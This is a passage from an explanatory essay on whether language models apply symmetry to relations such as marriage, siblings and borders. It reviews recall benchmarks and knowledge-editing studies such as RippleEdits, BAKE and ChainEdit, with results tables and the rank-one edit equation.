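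| | Antonyms | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 65% |
| Llama-3-70B, the best model | 67% | 34% |

The participants surely knew that if one word means the same as another, the reverse is also true. They still missed about a third of the synonym pairs, probably because most words have several synonyms and the expected one doesn't always come to mind. The study's answer lists averaged 3.0 synonyms per word but only 1.1 antonyms. A single person would probably have done worse than the pooled group.

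For synonyms, the gap between model types was smaller than one might expect. The masked models BERT-large and RoBERTa-large scored 28% and 27%, and the much larger autoregressive Llama-3-8B scored 21%.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores, because Cao and colleagues divide by all pairs, including those that a model gets wrong in both directions. For the ten couples above, their method would give 2/10, or 20%, instead of 40%.

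Siblings raise the same difficulty. The 2023 test accepted only one name, so it would mark "Maggie" wrong as Bart Simpson's sibling if the expected answer was "Lisa". Allowing the model five answers instead of one eases this problem, which may partly explain why BERT's score nearly tripled. But five attempts also make success more likely on any question.

For borders, a fairer method is to ask for the whole list of neighbours. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) describes a competition that does this. If a model names the set $S$, the correct set is $G$, and $T$ names match, the score is

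$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{|S|+|G|}.$$

Germany has nine neighbours. A model that named six of them and nothing else would score 12/15, or 80%. For a country with no land borders, an empty list gets full marks. This scoring doesn't test symmetry by itself, but comparing the lists could. A model that includes Luxembourg among Germany's neighbours should also include Germany among Luxembourg's.

### One famous partner

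In March 2025, *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* tested OLMo2-32B on real pairs from Wikidata, with questions such as "Is Ana married to Ben?" and "Is Ben married to Ana?" Putting both names in the question avoids the problem of multiple answers. The study used this model because its training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each name appeared in it.

The table covers pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times. It gives the share of true statements the model accepted when each name came first.

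| Relation | Other name under 1,000 times: famous first | Other name under 1,000 times: famous second | Other name 10,000–100,000 times: famous first | Other name 10,000–100,000 times: famous second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9% | 45.0% | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Twinned towns | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Borders | 14.7% | 14.1% | 50.7% | 48.5% |

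When a very famous person was married to an obscure one, swapping the order of their names changed the acceptance rate by 26 percentage points. The gap was smaller when the less famous partner was better known. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, although their training text is not public.

This is fairly strong evidence that the models don't apply symmetry consistently to real marriages. The two questions mean the same thing and neither required the model to recall a name, so a model that used the rule would answer both the same way. The researchers suggest that well-known people come first more often in the training text because they are more often the subjects of sentences. A model would then have seen "the star is married to the partner" more often than the reverse.

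Every statement in the test is true, however, so a model that tends to agree can score well. The researchers also tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each pair and counted a single yes as success, which favours such a model further. They treated both orders the same way, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the gap by itself. But the model might agree more readily when a sentence starts with a famous name, whoever comes next. Asking about false marriages between the star and a stranger would show how much of the gap comes from this bias.

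When both partners were very famous, the model accepted 66.6% of marriages in one order and 67.3% in the other. When two people are equally famous, the choice of whom to name first is arbitrary, so these averages should be about equal even if the model accepts many couples in only one order. They therefore don't show that it treats famous couples symmetrically. The study's significance test has the same limitation, because it compares the number of couples accepted only in the first order with the number accepted only in the second. If each number were 100, the test would find no difference, even though the model had contradicted itself on 200 couples. The share of couples that received the same answer in both orders would be a better measure.

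The low scores on borders contrast with the nearly perfect consistency that Kassner and colleagues found for BERT-like models. The choice of places may explain the difference. This study used 377,967 borders from Wikidata, which covers all kinds of places, not only countries, and many of them have little text written about them. When both places were very well known, the model accepted about 67% of borders in either order.

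### The marriages GPT-4.1 lists unprompted

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 generate the facts itself, whereas each of these tests starts from facts in an existing database. They prompted it for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about each new person or thing in its answers, and continued for ten layers. This produced 100 million facts about 6.1 million entities. An automatic check against web search results classified 75.5% of a sample as true.

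*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) checked whether GPT-4.1 lists symmetric facts in both directions, for example Ana as Ben's spouse and Ben as Ana's. Of the 20 most frequent symmetric relations, sibling was the most complete, with 23% of its facts present in both directions. Spouse was second, with 16%.

The share of couples listed in both directions is lower than 16%, because each such couple contributes two facts. Out of 100 spouse facts, 16 would make up 8 complete couples, and the other 84 would each concern a different couple, so 8 of the 92 couples, or about 9%, would be complete.

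Forgetting is only one possible reason for a missing direction. GPT-4.1 was not asked directly about Ben's marriage and may just have listed other facts about him. It may also have used a different name for Ana on Ben's page. At least 2% of the entities are duplicates of this kind. In other cases, the data links a fictional character to a real person. For example, it links the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* to Eliza Hamilton, whose own page describes the historical woman.

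To find out how much the method of listing mattered, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse facts with a missing counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the counterpart directly. The model gave the expected name 9% of the time, a different name 78% of the time, and no answer 13% of the time. So incomplete listing explains only a small part of the gap.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for a name, not for a judgement about marriage, so their result doesn't support their conclusion that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. It is better evidence of a failure to recall. Some answers counted as wrong may have been correct, because about 19% of the sampled facts about people were false. If Ana was never married to Ben, GPT-4.1 could have been right to name someone else as his wife. But false facts are too rare to explain most of the 78% error rate. The 100 facts were also harder than average,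 because the researchers picked them from cases where the model had already left out one direction.

The same data contains relations that look symmetric by accident. An automatic step that merged relations with similar names combined "founder" with "founder of", so a company and its founder could each appear as the founder of the other. Anyone who counted two-way facts without checking for this would credit or blame the model for a data-processing error.

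### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

The data on more recent models covers facts in general rather than symmetric relations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the name that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes earlier.

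The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the passage up to the missing name. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, supplied 95% to 98% of the names. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones about the facts it had stored. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

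Even without reasoning, a gap of 9 points is far smaller than the near-total failures on invented facts. The more likely explanation is that GPT-5 has probably read many of these facts in both orders, since well-documented facts appear in other orders besides Wikipedia's. The association view predicts this for famous couples. GPT-5 is also stronger than most of the models in the controlled experiments, but this is a less likely explanation because Lampinen and colleagues' Gemini model and Jeon and colleagues' Qwen model also failed almost completely after training on one order.

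Fame made a larger difference than direction. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro (February 2026) | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Points gained from reasoning | 11.3 | 20.1 |

The model had stored nearly all the facts about obscure subjects but often couldn't produce them when asked. If the same is true of marriages, the failure to name a little-known person's famous spouse may be a retrieval problem, which reasoning should help with.

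Multiple-choice results support the same conclusion. When the models were given four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. The researchers infer that the models hold the association in both directions. That is reasonable for the link between the two names, but the results don't show that the models used the relation. A model could pick Ana just because her name often occurs near Ben's.

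These results don't transfer directly to spouses and siblings. The researchers kept only questions with a single right answer, which excludes people with several siblings. They also left out facts that can change over time, as marriages can. And reversing a question about a marriage keeps the same relation, unlike reversing one about a concert venue, which swaps the roles of band and club.

The models in this study had no web search. A search tool would change what such a test measures, because the model could read the answer in an article that mentions the marriage. Since models can easily reverse a fact in the prompt, the remaining difficulty would be finding the right page. That could still be harder from one side of a marriage than the other. Ana's biography may name Ben, but if he has no biography of his own, a search for his name has to return a page about her.

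## Whether editing a marriage or sibling tie changes both directions

The main problem with testing models on real couples is that the training text may state their marriages in both directions. Model editing avoids this. A researcher can edit a model to name a spouse whom the person never married, then ask the model whom that spouse is married to. Nobody has written about the false marriage, so the model can't have memorised the reverse. Recent facts make a weaker test, since a marriage that is new to a database may already be in the training text.

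Suppose a model has learned that Ana is married to Ben and Dora to Ed, and a researcher changes Ana's spouse to Dora.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ana's spouse? | Ben | Dora | The edit itself |
| Who is Dora's spouse? | Ed | Ana | Symmetry |
| Who is Ben's spouse? | Ana | No longer Ana | Symmetry, and one spouse at a time |
| Who is Ed's spouse? | Dora | No longer Dora | Symmetry, and one spouse at a time |

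Only the question about Dora tests symmetry by itself. Ben and Ed have no new spouse, so a test can check only that the model no longer gives the old answer. Sibling edits are simpler because they add a name instead of replacing one. If Dora becomes Ana's sister, Ana keeps her other siblings, and Dora's list of siblings should now include Ana.

### Sibling edits in RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact also changes related facts. It has 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones, covering 54 relations. In one example, the musician Prince gains a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then complete "The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe is" with "Prince", which requires it to treat the relation as symmetric and recall the fact in reverse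 order. It should also still name Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, as his sibling.

The question about Carminowe belongs to a category called logical generalization. For each relation, the researchers listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for each. Symmetry is one of these rules. Another is that a person who gets a new mother should also get new siblings, aunts and uncles. The researchers averaged the results over all the rules, so the scores don't show how well the models handled symmetry.

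The table gives logical generalization scores for false facts about randomly chosen subjects and about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages. The scores cover only edits that worked, and only questions whose original answer the model knew.

| Model and method | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, edited with ROME | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA 7B, new fact in the prompt | 71.1% | 57.2% |
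| GPT-3, new fact in the prompt | 69.0% | 31.0% |

ROME rewrites a weight matrix in one layer to store the new fact. The prompt method doesn't change the weights and instead begins the question with a sentence such as "Imagine that Dora would have been the spouse of Ana." The prompt method did better than ROME on both sets of subjects, which fits the earlier finding that models can reverse facts in a prompt far more easily than facts in their weights.

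Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder because the model has learned more facts that would have to change. GPT-3, however, scored low at least partly because it often declined to answer. In a sample of 100 logical questions, it did so 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA. Declining to say who Carminowe's sibling is may be a response to the false premise rather than a failure to apply symmetry.

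### Reverse questions in BAKE

In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested reversal separately from other kinds of inference. They have since extended their benchmark, BAKE, to newer models such as Qwen-3. BAKE contains 4,694 false facts about 25 relations whose reverse question should have one answer, and 3,184 about 20 relations whose reverse question may have several. The researchers ask only yes-or-no questions about the second group, where sibling and "borders" would belong.

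The first group includes marriages. In one example, the researchers change the spouse of Hazel Hawke from Bob Hawke, a former prime minister of Australia, to Norodom Sihanouk, a former king of Cambodia. They then have the model complete "Norodom Sihanouk, who is the spouse of" and ask it whether Sihanouk is the spouse of Hazel Hawke. They also check that the model still gives Bob Hawke as the spouse of Blanche d'Alpuget, whom he also married. They don't ask the model for Bob Hawke's own spouse in this example.

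Of the four kinds of query described earlier, these require reverse recall but not symmetry. "Who is the spouse of Norodom Sihanouk?" would require both.

These are the results for LLaMA-3 8B on the 25 relations.

| Method | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
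| WISE | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

AlphaEdit changes the weights but is designed to leave other facts unchanged. WISE keeps edits in a separate memory module. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with similar worked examples. All five methods taught the model the new fact, but only IKE let it answer the reverse question with any regularity. The pattern was the same for Qwen-3 8B, which scored 8.96% on the reverse question with WISE and 48.17% with IKE.

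Each score is an average over all 25 relations. Most of these are probably not symmetric, judging by other examples such as capital, currency and composer, so marriages could have scored higher than the average. If each relation supplied the same number of edits, about 188 would be marriages. AlphaEdit's 0.88% amounts to about 41 successes, so even if every success were a marriage, its score for marriages would be only 22%. The same rough calculation gives at most 6% for ROME.

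The test is also hard for a reason unrelated to reversal, which is that the new answer has to displace an old one. Xu and colleagues kept an edit only if the model already answered the reverse question correctly, in the example by naming Sihanouk's real wife. This could hide partial learning, because an edit might raise the probability of Hazel Hawke without making her the top answer. When the researchers measured probabilities in LLaMA-3, the probability of the new answer stayed the same or fell for most methods, and that of the old answer hardly changed. Berglund and colleagues found much the same with invented people, whose names had no older facts to compete with.

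Competition from old facts helps explain why IKE succeeded only about half the time, when Berglund and colleagues' models reversed facts in the prompt almost perfectly. In a sample of 1,000 of IKE's answers, most of the wrong ones gave the original fact, even though the prompt stated the new marriage.

### Why a weight edit works in one direction

The equation behind these edits largely explains the near-zero scores. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe the common approach, which treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key into a value. To change Ana's spouse, an editor takes the key $k$ from the last token of Ana's name and finds a value $v^*$ that makes the model say "Dora". In its simplest form, the new matrix is

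$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^\top,$$

where $\hat{k}$ is a scaled direction chosen so that $\hat{k}^\top k = 1$. Ana's key now produces $v^*$. For any other name, with key $k'$, the output changes by

$$W'k' - Wk' = (\hat{k}^\top k')\,(v^* - Wk).$$

When the question is about Dora, $k'$ is Dora's key. If it has little in common with Ana's key, the edit has almost no effect. If the two keys overlap, the edit pushes the model towards saying "Dora", because $v^*$ encodes "Dora". In either case, the edit does not make the model say "Ana", because the reverse link is a separate entry in the memory, as in the four-name example.

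This may also be why yes-or-no questions gave better results. "Is Norodom Sihanouk the spouse of Hazel Hawke?" contains Hazel Hawke's name, so her key can activate the edit, and the model can compare the result with the other name in the question. The open question contains only Sihanouk's name. The model could therefore answer "yes" to the first question without having stored anything in the reverse direction. The "yes" could also come from a general tendency to answer "yes" after editing. Asking whether Sihanouk is the spouse of some other woman would test this.

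### Writing the implied facts as well

Better weight-editing methods have made little difference to logical generalization. Park and colleagues designed SUIT to disturb a model less than earlier methods do, by restricting the key and value to the features that matter for the edit. On 100 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits, SUIT scored 25.7%, against 21.0% for AlphaEdit and 18.8% for MEMIT, an older method that spreads an edit over several layers. With so few edits, the gap between SUIT and AlphaEdit could easily be due to chance.

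Larger gains have come from also editing the related facts. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It searches Wikidata for relations that often lead from the second name in a fact back to the first, which for spouse should be spouse itself. It also looks for chains, such as the mother being the father's spouse. It then asks the language model whether each of these rules is true, and uses those the model accepts to work out which other facts an edit implies. All of these facts are written into the model together. With this procedure, MEMIT's score on Llama-3 8B rose from 18.6% to 58.7%.

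This result is not evidence that the model can infer the reverse of a marriage, because ChainEdit would write "Dora's spouse is Ana" as a separate edit. A correct answer about Dora would show only that the second edit worked. The list of rules specifies that "spouse" can be reversed and "parent" can't, and the edited weights need not contain that knowledge. This resembles the association view's explanation for real couples.

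The scores without ChainEdit are more informative, because they show that the model did not apply the rules to a newly edited fact even though it had accepted them when prompted. To check whether missing facts caused this, Dong and colleagues removed every question that depended on a fact the model hadn't learned. The score for an improved version of MEMIT rose only from 19.3% to 19.5%. Supplying the missing facts in the prompt raised it only to 33.1%. This supports the mixed position described earlier, that a model can learn a rule without being able to apply it to facts stored in its weights.

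Sibling edits show why an average over many rules is hard to interpret. If Alice and Carol become siblings, they should have the same father, but the edit doesn't determine whether he is Alice's original father or Carol's. Dong and colleagues write both possibilities into their rules and leave the choice to the user. Symmetry involves no such choice, because each is the other's sibling whoever their father is. A separate score for symmetry would therefore be easier to interpret than the combined one.

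Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, also edit the implied facts, but choose all the new values together to keep them from interfering with one another. They gave the competing methods the same implied facts to edit, which accounts for most of the difference between the two columns below.

| Method | Only the original edit | Implied facts edited too |
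|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6% | 58.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 21.0% | 60.5% |
| SUIT | 25.7% | 61.6% |
| Joint Neighborhood Optimization | not tested | 72.1% |

The figures for MEMIT come from Dong and colleagues. For AlphaEdit and SUIT, the first column comes from Park and colleagues and the second from Huang and colleagues, who made hundreds of successive edits to LLaMA-3 8B. The comparison is therefore approximate. Even with the best method, which is meant to write the implied facts directly, the edited model answered more than a quarter of the logical questions incorrectly.

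Spreading an edit further also risks changing facts that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues found that, across five methods, editing GPT-J broke about 65% of the nearby facts they wanted to preserve. A good edit to Ana's marriage has to change the model's answer about Dora's spouse but not its answer about Dora's birthplace.

### Edits to diffusion models

Masked diffusion models can use the text on both sides of a gap, so they might do better. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested this on BAKE with LLaDA and Dream, a similar model with 7 billion parameters. An ordinary edit hides Dora in "Ana's spouse is Dora" and changes what the model retrieves for Ana. To edit the reverse direction, Guo and colleagues hid Ana and changed what the model retrieves for Dora. Their full method also hides parts of the relation's wording, so that the edit still works when a question uses different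 words.

| Edit | LLaDA, reverse questions | Dream, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35% | 20.26% |
| Forward only | 22.52% | 20.13% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.03% | 72.97% |
| Both, with varied masking | 63.24% | 83.57% |

Even the unedited models scored above 20%, so the scoring differs from Xu and colleagues', and the changes in score matter more than the scores themselves. A forward edit made no real difference to reverse questions in either model, while writing the reverse direction made a large difference.

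The researchers also measured how strongly a question activated the edit in LLaDA ($\hat{k}^\top k'$ in the equation above). After a forward edit, a reworded forward question activated the edit at about 61% of full strength, and a reverse question at 8%. Adding the reverse edit raised activation for reverse questions to 56%.

A forward edit hides only one of the two names, so it loses the advantage of masked training, much as the question stage in He and colleagues' work did.

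### What an edit can reveal about stored marriages

Any conclusion about memory drawn from these results is open to a serious objection. During training, a model learns about a marriage through many updates to all its layers, whereas an editor changes a few matrices at a location the researcher chose, often using a single key. If the reverse answer stays the same, the editor may not have changed the weights responsible for it.

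This objection is convincing for methods like ROME and AlphaEdit. A model could represent marriage as symmetric and work out each person's spouse from that person's vector. Changing what it retrieves from Ana would leave Dora's vector unchanged, so the model would fail the reverse question even though it had a good rule. This failure therefore can't rule out the rule view.

The narrowness of the edits is less convincing as an explanation for all the failures, because broader methods fail too. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, scored only 23.7% on logical generalization in Dong and colleagues' experiments when they left out the implied facts. Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 hardly ever reversed a fact. Narrow edits also don't always stay in one direction. In the family experiment, fine-tuning one matrix on a new marriage also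 changed related facts in models that had learned to reverse facts and had a bilinear structure.

Xu and colleagues' simplest method, which fine-tunes a single layer, is close to the one in the family experiment, but it added almost none of the reverse facts to LLaMA-3. This suggests that LLaMA-3 lacks something the successful family models had, though the comparison is not controlled. The family models were small, contained only information about families, and responded best to edits in their early layers. In LLaMA-3, the edits also had to override existing information about the new spouse.

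A question about Ben would better test how a model stores what it learned in training. The marriage between Ana and Dora is new, but the model learned about Ana and Ben's marriage from ordinary text. If both directions of that earlier marriage depended on a single record, overwriting the record should also affect the answer about Ben. RippleEdits can include questions about the former partner, but it combines them with its other questions.

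Even this test could mislead, because a model that still named Ana as Ben's spouse might have either two separate records or one shared record that the edit bypassed by changing only what the model retrieves from Ana's name. Erasing the marriage would be more informative than replacing it. A researcher could train the model, without supplying another name, until it no longer named Ben as Ana's spouse, and then test whether it could still name Ana as Ben's. The researcher would need to repeat this with an asymmetric relation such as parent, since damage to everything the model knew about Ana could remove both answers for either relation.
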